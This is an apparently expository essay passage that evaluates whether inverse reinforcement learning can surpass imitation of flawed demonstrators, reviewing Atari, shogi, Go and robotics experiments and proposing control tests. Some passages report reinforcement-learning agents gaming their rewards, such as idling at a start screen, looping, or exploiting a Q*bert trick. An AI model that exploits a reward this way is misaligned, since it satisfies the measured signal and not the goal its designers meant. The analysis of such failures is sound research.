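Brown and colleagues rank behaviour without asking a person, by adding random actions to a clone and assuming that more randomness makes it worse. This is also an assumption about error, and it can lead the method to reward a systematic mistake. If a player nearly always grabs a poisoned pawn, adding noise makes the grab rarer, so the ranking associates grabbing the pawn with good play. They also added recordings in which the agent did nothing and ranked them last. Without these, some agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards.

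A fair comparison gives the clone the same information as the reward learner. If the reward learner's data includes who won each game, the clone can learn from the winners' moves alone. If the data includes rankings of the recordings, the clone can copy only the best ones.

Scarce data can also favour the reward learner. For the robot simulations in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of each expert recording to make imitation harder. They acknowledge that cloning is competitive with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method when the recordings are complete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recommends the stronger assumptions of IRL when data are scarce or the situation changes. An advantage with little data therefore doesn't contradict the convergence claim.

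Limiting the rewards a learner can consider can give it an advantage over imitation that lasts even with unlimited data. If an Atari learner can only choose how much to value each brick that disappears, it cannot represent a preference for the player's mistakes. It may play very well, but the designer has supplied most of the goal. Comparing it with a learner that has no expert, like the one in Syed and Schapire's driving test, would reveal this.

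Changing the demonstrator's goal is another good control. Cannell suggested a variation in which the experts maximise the game's score without killing any other agents. A learner that infers goals should also avoid killing, while one whose reward class contains only the score will still kill other agents.

### Rewards for staying alive

In many games and robot tasks, an episode ends when the agent fails. An agent that receives the same positive reward at every step therefore gets more total reward the longer it avoids failure, even though the reward contains no information about the task.

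Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this with adversarial imitation. The learner's reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. They replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration, and it outperformed behavioural cloning.

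The same reward can prevent imitation when the task is to finish quickly. In one example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a looping agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before reaching the goal. The ideal classifier gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0 for moving back and 1.10 for entering the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, so the reward favors looping. On a robot-arm task that required speed, an agent trained with this kind of reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

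A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and proposes rewards that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such rewards may not be enough, because the classifier easily recognises the learner's actions early in training. The reward is then mostly negative, and the agent learns to finish early. They fix this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of setting it to zero.

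Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, isolated the bias in two small tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward for each step is 1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of Ho and Ermon's method matched the expert in the task with positive rewards but did worse than random in the other. A third implementation showed the opposite pattern. Someone who tested only one of these tasks could have mistaken the effect of a programming detail for an ability to infer goals.

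Atari games have the same weakness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, report that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. Brown and colleagues ran this control on seven games, using partly trained programs as the demonstrators:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Agent rewarded for staying alive |
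|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 |

Agents trained on the constant reward outscored the best demonstration in three games and the average demonstration in four. The constant reward failed in Enduro and Seaquest because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. A reward learner that outscores its demonstrators in Breakout may therefore have learned very little from them, while doing so in Enduro or Seaquest is better evidence of learning.

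Removing the signal that an episode has ended reduces the problem but doesn't make the game neutral. Burda and colleagues removed both this signal and the score, then rewarded agents for reaching situations they could not predict. The agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. They learned to avoid dying because it returned them to the familiar opening. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a task, which would explain why rewarding curiosity often raises the score.

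The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, recommends testing only with fixed-length episodes. It notes that in some common variable-length tasks, a learner needs only "a single bit" about the reward, which is whether it is positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues' correction lets different methods use this clue equally but does not remove it. Ordinary cloning cannot use the clue because it learns from individual actions, so the clue favours reward learners in the comparison that Cannell proposed. For its own benchmarks, *imitation* (2022) reconfigured three simulated robots, including Hopper, so that episodes continue after a fall.

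Fixed lengths do not help if the recordings themselves stop early after failures. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents that learn from a fixed dataset and avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show. The rewards were zero, random or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Many of these agents outperformed both the policy that had produced the data and its clone. In a small grid example, recordings that touched lava stopped early, so an agent that tried to stay in parts of the grid that the recordings covered well learned to avoid lava and reach the goal under any of the wrong rewards.

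Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a standard control. For IRL, this means replacing the inferred reward with a constant, random or reversed one and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Only the improvement over the best agent trained with a wrong reward is evidence that the inferred reward matters.

### Growing the data and the reward model together

To test Christiano's claim, researchers need demonstrators whose systematic errors they know. They could use chess endings that a tablebase covers and build two programs, one that errs at random and one that usually captures an undefended piece even when the capture throws away a win. The error rates could be set so that both programs score equally well. The modal policy would correct the random errors but make the bad capture every time.

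The researchers would give the learner the moves but not the results, and would consult the tablebase only after fixing every setting and choosing which runs to report. When one ending finished, the program would set up another, so that every episode had the same length. The researchers would then increase the number of recorded moves and the capacity of the reward model, from a model that uses a few features of the position to a large network that takes the full history as input, including the last move.

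An experiment that uses only one amount of data can mislead. The club player described earlier captures a pawn 60 per cent of the time, moves the rook 30 per cent and moves the king 10 per cent, and these moves have winning chances of 50, 80 and 10 per cent. In a game made up of such positions, the best-fitting Boltzmann model with a reward for winning predicts frequencies of about 33, 45 and 22 per cent. A reward for copying the player predicts the true frequencies, so its log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.157 per move. If the copying reward takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and the prior halves a reward's probability for each bit, it becomes the more probable explanation after about 4,400 moves.

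With 500 moves, this learner infers a reward for winning, plays the rook move and wins 80 per cent of the time. With 50,000 moves, it infers the copying reward, captures the pawn and wins 50 per cent of the time, like the modal policy. An experiment that stopped at 500 moves would show a large advantage for IRL, even though Christiano's claim is correct for this learner.

The reward model must also grow. A reward restricted to winning would lead to the rook move no matter how much data the learner had, so it would not test the claim about a rich state space. Researchers can check whether the model is flexible enough by measuring how well the fitted reward and assumed planner together predict new moves. If their log loss stays well above the clone's, the learner hasn't reached the limit Christiano described, perhaps because the model is too small or training failed.

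If Christiano is right, the reward learner's advantage over the modal policy shrinks towards zero as data and capacity grow, and the learner goes back to making the bad capture. Methods that drop a randomness bonus can beat the modal policy by following the most likely sequence of human moves, so an experiment must also compare them to the clone with search. If that clone did equally well, the gain would not come from inferring what the player wanted.

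A learner with a correct error model keeps its advantage over imitation however much data it gets. If it correctly assumes that the player overrates captures, it can explain the player's moves with a reward for winning, and no reward for copying those moves fits better. The learner should improve on the player mainly in positions where the player makes that mistake, so researchers should report how often the learner avoids it as well as its overall score.

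Reversing the player's error would test whether the learner's assumption about that error is responsible for the gain. If the same learner watches a player who underrates captures instead of overrating them, it should correct in the wrong direction and score lower. If it improves just as much, something other than the error model is producing the gain.

Programs with artificial errors are only a starting point, since people may err in ways that no designer has listed. With enough human games, researchers could use the tablebase to find endings where the most common human move gives away a win or a draw. They would have to keep the tablebase's labels from the learner and reserve some of these endings for the final test. If a reward learner kept finding the right move in the reserved endings as the record of games and the reward model grew, it would be doing more than taking a vote among the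 players, because a vote would choose the most common move, which is a mistake in these endings.

### Criteria for judging a published result

| Criterion | What the experiment should include | What could explain the gain otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | No use of the true score in training, tuning or choosing runs | Learning or selecting from the score |
| Random errors | A comparison with the modal policy | Always taking the most common action |
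| Planning | A clone with the same search | Search without an inferred goal |
| Information | The same rankings, outcomes and labels for the clone | Knowing which behaviour was good |
| Uninformative rewards | Constant, random and reversed rewards, with fixed-length episodes | Staying alive or staying close to the data |
| Role of the demonstrations | Demonstrators with a different goal, or none | A goal supplied by the reward class |
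| Systematic errors | Known situations in which the most common action is wrong | Correcting only random mistakes |
| Scaling | Growing data and reward-model capacity, with prediction as good as the clone's | Too little data or too small a reward class |

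## Experiments that learn rewards or evaluations from play

Nine years before Cannell proposed his test, a shogi programmer ran a similar one. He fitted a program's evaluation of positions to the moves of human experts, then let the program search further ahead than it had during the fitting. Other researchers later tried to infer rewards from recordings of Atari play and from people controlling robots. Most of these learners received information besides the demonstrations, such as the rules for winning or a ranking of the recordings, so their success is limited evidence about Christiano's claim.

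### Bonanza and the search behind it

Programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, search ahead and use an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. Programmers used to set most of the function's parameters by hand. Kunihito Hoki's 2006 paper *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* described how his program Bonanza set more than 10,000 of them from about 60,000 recorded games. Hoki believed this was the first practical method for setting them automatically in chess or any of its variants.

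Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, describe a later version trained on about 48,000 games, most of them between professionals. For each recorded position, let d be the expert's move, m any other legal move, and s the score that the program's search gives to a move. Training minimises

Σ 1/(1 + exp(a[s(d) − s(m)])), summed over all positions and all other moves m

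plus terms that keep the weights from growing too large. With their setting of a, a rival move that scores one pawn more than the expert's adds 0.97 to the sum, and one that scores a pawn less adds 0.03. The sum is therefore a smoothed count of the moves that the program rates above the expert's. During training the program looks only one move ahead and then follows any captures until the position is quiet. It adjusts the weights, searches again with the new weights, and repeats this up to 200 times.

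The objective has a simple limit if the score of every move can vary freely. (The derivation is worked out here and does not come from their paper.) Suppose experts choose one move with frequency p₁ and another with frequency p₂, and the first scores x more than the second. Because T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(ax)) and T(−x) add up to 1, the pair contributes

p₁T(x) + p₂T(−x) = p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)T(x)

If p₁ is larger, this falls as x rises, so the more common move gets the higher score and the shallow search plays it. However, Hoki and Kaneko removed duplicates, so that each combination of position and move counts only once. A move played once in a position then counts as much as a move played a thousand times. For the chess players who split 45/35/20, the objective would rate the three moves above those that nobody plays, but would not rank the three against each other. In practice few positions recur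 after the opening, and the program has to generalise through weights that many positions share.

Bonanza then keeps the fitted evaluation and searches more deeply. Hoki and Kaneko measured what the extra search and the learned evaluation each contributed, in matches of about a thousand games:

| Search depth (moves by either side) | Wins against the same program searching one move less | Wins at equal depth against a version without the largest group of weights |
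|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 77% |
| 3 | 89% | 75% |
| 4 | 82% | 77% |
| 5 | 85% | 82% |
| 6 | 78% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 85% |
| 8 | 78% | 84% |

Each extra move of search added at least 200 rating points in these matches. With search held constant, as in the right-hand column, the better evaluation still won about four games in five. So an evaluation fitted to a shallow search was still useful in a deep one, as Cannell hoped a learned goal would be when an engineer gave it to a better planner.

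There is less evidence from games against people. Hoki and Kaneko wrote that no shogi evaluation function could yet outplay grandmasters, whereas some chess ones could. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 and 2013, but in 2007 it lost a public game to Akira Watanabe, who held one of shogi's highest titles. In 2013 five other programs played five active professionals and won three games, lost one and drew one. According to Hoki and Kaneko, two of the winners, ponanza and GPS Shogi, had used variants of Bonanza's method, and the third, Tsutsukana, had used a method influenced by it. GPS Shogi ran on several hundred computers, so its win owed much to raw search.

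In another experiment, Hoki and Kaneko trained the evaluation on games by amateurs of different strengths and played each resulting version against the version trained on expert games, with equal thinking time. The version trained on the weakest amateurs, rated 1010 to 1279, won 33 per cent of its games, and the version trained on amateurs rated 2050 or more won 42 per cent. These results put the two programs only about 70 rating points apart, although the two groups of players were at least 770 points apart. A program with a good search seems to inherit little of its demonstrators' weakness. But all the amateur versions started from weights already fitted to expert games, which may have hidden much of the difference.

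Bonanza only partly meets the previous section's criterion for planning, because nobody gave the same search to a clone. Bonanza also had the true goal from the start, since its search recognises checkmate. What it learned from people was closer to the value function V than to the reward R. It is therefore good evidence that values learned from human moves can support play well above the level of a copy, but it provides little evidence about whether a learner can discover from those moves what the players want.

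### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known comparisons between imitating people and surpassing them come from Go, in experiments that gave the learner the goal directly. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, by David Silver and colleagues, describes a network trained to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on a Go server. It predicted 57 per cent of the moves in games it had not seen. A second network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80 per cent of its games against the first network when neither searched ahead.

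The DeepMind team sampled moves from the output probabilities of the network trained on wins. If they did the same for the clone, some of the gap may come from sharpening, since training on wins tends to concentrate probability on a few moves. A clone that always played its most likely move would have been a fairer opponent. Inside AlphaGo's search, though, the clone was better than the network trained on wins at suggesting moves to examine. The team attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins favours a single best one.

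AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned only from games against itself. A network of the same design, trained on human games for comparison, predicted about 60 per cent of human moves. The self-taught network predicted fewer, yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played without search.

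These experiments show how far Go programs can surpass imitation of human play, and that better prediction of human moves need not mean better play. They don't test IRL, because every self-play game was scored by the rules of Go, so no network had to infer from human behaviour that the players wanted to win.

### IRL on Atari without rankings

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) came closest to the experiment Cannell described. They noted that no IRL algorithm had reached human level on Atari, although programs trained on the score already beat people in 70 per cent of the games. Part of the difficulty is the size of the input. After standard processing, an Atari state consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid on which researchers tested many IRL methods.

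They adapted adversarial IRL, a relative of Ho and Ermon's method in which the classifier must have the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the reward it trains on. When training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than a guess, so D is one half and f(s, a) equals log π(a|s), with π now the expert's policy. This is the reward that Cao and colleagues' theorem gives when v is 0 everywhere and the bonus for randomness has a weight of 1. Complete success would therefore mean copying the expert, and any advantage over the expert would have to come from what a planner later did with f.

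The demonstrators were programs trained on the true score, and the learner received eight recordings of their play. On Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert. On the racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points and the basic method scored zero, like random play. Training the classifier on a larger sample of the learner's behaviour and giving the classifier a compressed description of the screen helped the method score some points. The improved agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still drove into other cars.

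Tucker and colleagues traced much of the trouble to overfitting. The classifier memorised the eight recordings and often classified new play by the same expert as fake. An agent cannot learn much from a reward that is high only for particular recordings. They also cited an earlier attempt by Uchibe, whose IRL agents rarely did better than agents trained by behavioural cloning.

This result counts against Cannell's forecast that an IRL agent would approach the strength of DeepMind's original program. It doesn't support Christiano's claim either, because that claim is about a limit the learner never got near.

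In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on a reward fitted to people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. A 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, and its agents beat the best demonstration in three of nine games. The researchers used about 3,400 comparisons per game, which they generated from the true score.

### Ranked recordings

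If someone says which recordings are better, the learner no longer has to assume that the demonstrator played well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward r(s) to each state. Let R(x) be the sum of these rewards over recording x. Training makes the network predict the rankings through

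P(y is better than x) = exp(R(y)) / [exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))]

A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but it gives every comparison a probability of one half, so the rankings rule it out. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises the fitted reward. If the network learns, for example, that better games of Breakout have fewer bricks left, it can give a high reward to a screen with no bricks, although no demonstrator cleared them all.

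The demonstrations for each Atari game were 12 recordings of a program at different stages of its training, ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the score and lives on the screen. The clone in the table had to infer the actions from the recordings, as T-REX never sees actions. The last column repeats the constant-reward control from the later study of D-REX, by three of the same researchers, and Hero was not among its games:

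| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Clone | Rewarded only for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 624 |

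T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. However, the control, an agent that learned nothing from any recording, would also have beaten the best demonstration in five of those seven, and it outscored T-REX in Beam Rider. Enduro and Seaquest are the convincing cases because staying alive earns almost nothing there. T-REX's wide margin over the control in Breakout also suggests that its reward contained something useful. The comparison with the control is approximate because the two columns come from separate studies.

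The way the researchers chose training segments may have strengthened the link with survival. They compared short segments from two recordings, and the segment from the better recording always started at the same point in the game as the other segment or later. They said this encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. This usually helps, but it is an assumption about the goal that didn't come from the demonstrator.

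The Q*bert score is misleading because the agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board for points, which none of the demonstrations showed. Its learned reward tracked the true score poorly outside the range of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long rallies that neither side wins. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the agent scored nothing.

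Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, which brings the experiment closer to Cannell's. T-REX outscored the best human recording in Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It scored lower than the best recording in Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600). Like Hero, these two games require finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

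These recordings were ranked by true score, which gave the learner information that an ordinary clone lacks. In another test, paid workers read a short description of the game, watched pairs of the original recordings made by a program, and chose the better one in each pair. Their majority choices were right between 59 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers did little better than chance, the agent scored almost nothing. This test is fairer because the workers could not see the true scores, but the learner still received information about which behaviour was good. The reported results in both tests come from the best of three training runs, as judged by true score.

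Training the clone on only the best recordings worked no better than training it on all twelve, probably because so few remained. No version of the experiment had enough data to give the clone a fair chance. The clone scored below the average demonstration in every game, so beating it by a large margin is easy and provides little evidence about the modal policy.

The robot simulations had a similar problem. The best demonstration for Hopper, a one-legged robot, covered 3.70 units of distance, and T-REX covered 15.13. Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, which aims only to match its demonstrator, covered 8.09. It also beat the best demonstration when it learned from better sets of demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that a constant reward is enough to get Hopper moving, so some of this distance may come from a reward for not falling over. In Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX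 covered 7.34 units, while the best demonstration covered 54.64.

### When extrapolation works

The condition in the previous section requires a demonstrator with enough room for improvement and a learned reward with small enough errors. Rankings reduce these errors. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out the weights that would give the opposite ranking. Brown and colleagues prove that k comparisons drawn at random from all possible ones are enough to remove a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the candidate weights, so seven comparisons remove 99 per cent.

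Twelve recordings yield 66 comparisons, but these comparisons are not random. When the recordings come from successive stages of one training run, the comparisons mostly repeat the same information, that later play is better, and any feature that grows with training will fit it. The results in Pong and Hero show that 66 comparisons can reveal little about the reward when the features are learned from pixels.

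A more direct check compares the learned reward with the true score on play better than any demonstration. T-REX's reward kept rising with the score in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five. The check needs the true score, so a designer can use it to explain a success but not to decide in advance whether to trust the reward. On Hopper, T-REX also worked fairly well until about 15 per cent of the comparisons were wrong.

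D-REX, described in the previous section, adds noise to a clone, ranks the noisier play lower, and learns a reward from these rankings as T-REX does. It beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games, all except Pong. Agents rewarded only for staying alive had also beaten the best demonstration in three of those six, so the results in the other three, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, are better evidence for D-REX.

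Nobody ranks anything for D-REX, so it is the better test of what demonstrations alone can yield. All its comparisons come from the clone. With unlimited data and a reward that may depend on the last action, it is possible to work out what the ranking step produces. (This derivation, too, does not come from a published paper.) Suppose half of the games come from a perfect clone and half from a program that picks among the k(s) legal moves at random, and the learner ranks every clone game above every random game. The total reward that best predicts these rankings is

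R(game) = log [P_clone(game)/P_random(game)] = Σ log[k(s) π(a|s)]

up to a constant. The opponent's moves have the same probability in both cases and cancel. If the three moves from the 45/35/20 example were the only legal ones, the pawn push would get log(3 × 0.45) = 0.30, the knight move 0.05 and castling −0.51.

In a single position the planner therefore pushes the pawn, as the modal policy would. Over a whole game it searches for likely sequences of human moves, with some preference for positions that offer many legal moves. In this limit, D-REX behaves much as Christiano predicted four years before it appeared. Its automatic rankings add an assumption about noise but no evidence about what the player wants.

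The Atari version is far from this limit. Its reward network takes only the screen as input, not the action, so it cannot easily reward a particular human habit. Its gains must come from that restriction, from what the planner finds in the game, or from the assumption that noise makes play worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, which can then reach states that no recording covered, where the reward is unreliable.

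### Helicopters, joysticks and other robots

In 2008 Adam Coates, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a system that flew aerobatic manoeuvres with a remote-controlled helicopter better than the expert pilot it learned from. They recorded the pilot's flights, none of which was perfect, and assumed that he intended the same path each time he flew a manoeuvre but deviated from it randomly and flew at a slightly different pace. Their algorithm alternated between lining up the flights in time and estimating the common path. A controller then followed that path, using a model of the helicopter learned from the same flights.

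The researchers reported that the helicopter flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in every case. It performed the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs (in which it swings like an upside-down pendulum), as well as a complete air show. Here the intended path serves as the reward, and the controller serves as a better planner than the pilot's.

The method uses the same error model as the vote among chess players, adapted to continuous motion. If the pilot drifts left in one flip and right in the next, the errors cancel out in the estimated path, but a leftward drift in every flip remains. The researchers could correct a consistent error by adding their own knowledge of the manoeuvre, for instance that the helicopter should stay in one spot, but that correction doesn't come from the flights. They also had no hidden score and judged the flights by the paths flown, which is reasonable for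 a loop but leaves most of the controls in the previous section untried.

Recent work studies demonstrators who know what to do but cannot show it well. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some of its joints at a time. Their recordings are slow and jerky, although the arm can move all its joints at once. Every demonstrator switches back and forth between sets of joints, so even the most common action at each moment is a bad one.

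Their method infers a reward from the states and ignores the actions. A state n steps from the end of a demonstration gets a closeness to the goal of δⁿ, where δ is a little below 1, and the reward for a step is the increase in closeness. Earlier methods of this kind gave unfamiliar states a closeness of zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The new method estimates their closeness from the familiar states before and after them. If the robot leaves a familiar state 40 steps from the goal and, four steps later, reaches another that is 20 steps from the goal, the three states in between count as 35, 30 and 25 steps away, so each step of the shortcut earns a positive reward.

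In a real test, the arm took 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it elsewhere with a policy that imitated the demonstrations, and 12 seconds with the new policy. That is about eight times faster, although the abstract gives the figure as ten. The learner corrected an error that all its demonstrators shared, which neither cloning nor the modal policy could have done.

The correction depends on knowing which part of the demonstrations is wrong. Li, Jain and colleagues assume that demonstrators reach the right goal and do as well as the joystick allows. The end of each recording then defines success, and the method can improve on everything before it. The preference for speed is also partly built in, because the planner discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the increases in closeness along a route add up to the closeness at the end minus the closeness at the start, which is the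 same for a fast route and a slow one. If the operators always put the object down slightly to the left of the target, the method would treat that position as the goal and learn to reach it quickly.

Some studies with similar titles do not infer a reward. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) let an agent use recordings of an imperfect expert while it also learned from the true reward. Its returns were up to 130 per cent higher than those of a standard method trained without the expert. The agent can detect the expert's mistakes because the environment provides the true reward, as in AlphaGo's self-play.

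In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022), five people collected coins in a virtual field, and the researchers trained a separate clone on each of 50 eight-minute runs. None of the clones collected as many coins as the people. Each coin disappears once somebody collects it, and a person can remember which areas are already empty. The clone received only its position, whether a coin was near, and in which direction. Because it lacked information its demonstrator had used, a reward learner could have beaten this baseline and still been worse than the person. After further training on the true reward, the agents beat the average person in 78 per cent of cases and the person they had copied in 62 per cent.

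### Shared errors and larger reward models

Two of the criteria matter most for Christiano's claim, and few experiments address either. One is that the demonstrators make known errors so regularly that the most common action is wrong. The joystick study meets this criterion, and so does Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 test in which a simulated hand circled a consistently wrong position. Both learners corrected the error, but neither had to identify the mistakes from behaviour alone. The designers of one knew that the recordings ended at the goal, and the designers of the other supplied thousands of examples labelled with the true reward.

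The other criterion is to enlarge the reward model and the record together until the model predicts the demonstrator as well as a clone does. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments above does this. Their designers wanted robots and agents that perform well, and a reward flexible enough to reproduce every habit of the demonstrator would make that harder.

Bonanza provides the closest evidence on whether extra capacity pulls a program back towards merely copying people, although its makers were not testing a theory. Hoki and Kaneko enlarged its evaluation function from 13 weights, one for the value of each type of piece, to about 60,000, then to about 2.5 million and finally to more than 40 million. The largest version agreed most often with the experts' moves and was also the strongest player. If the extra capacity had begun to pull the program back towards copying, its strength should have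 levelled off or fallen while agreement kept rising.

But the largest version still chose the expert's move in only 37 per cent of new positions, and the number of games did not grow with the number of weights. Without the penalty on large weights, the program's agreement with its training games kept rising, while its agreement with new games began to fall after about 50 rounds. This suggests there was too little data for so many weights, whereas Christiano's claim is about what happens when there is always enough data.
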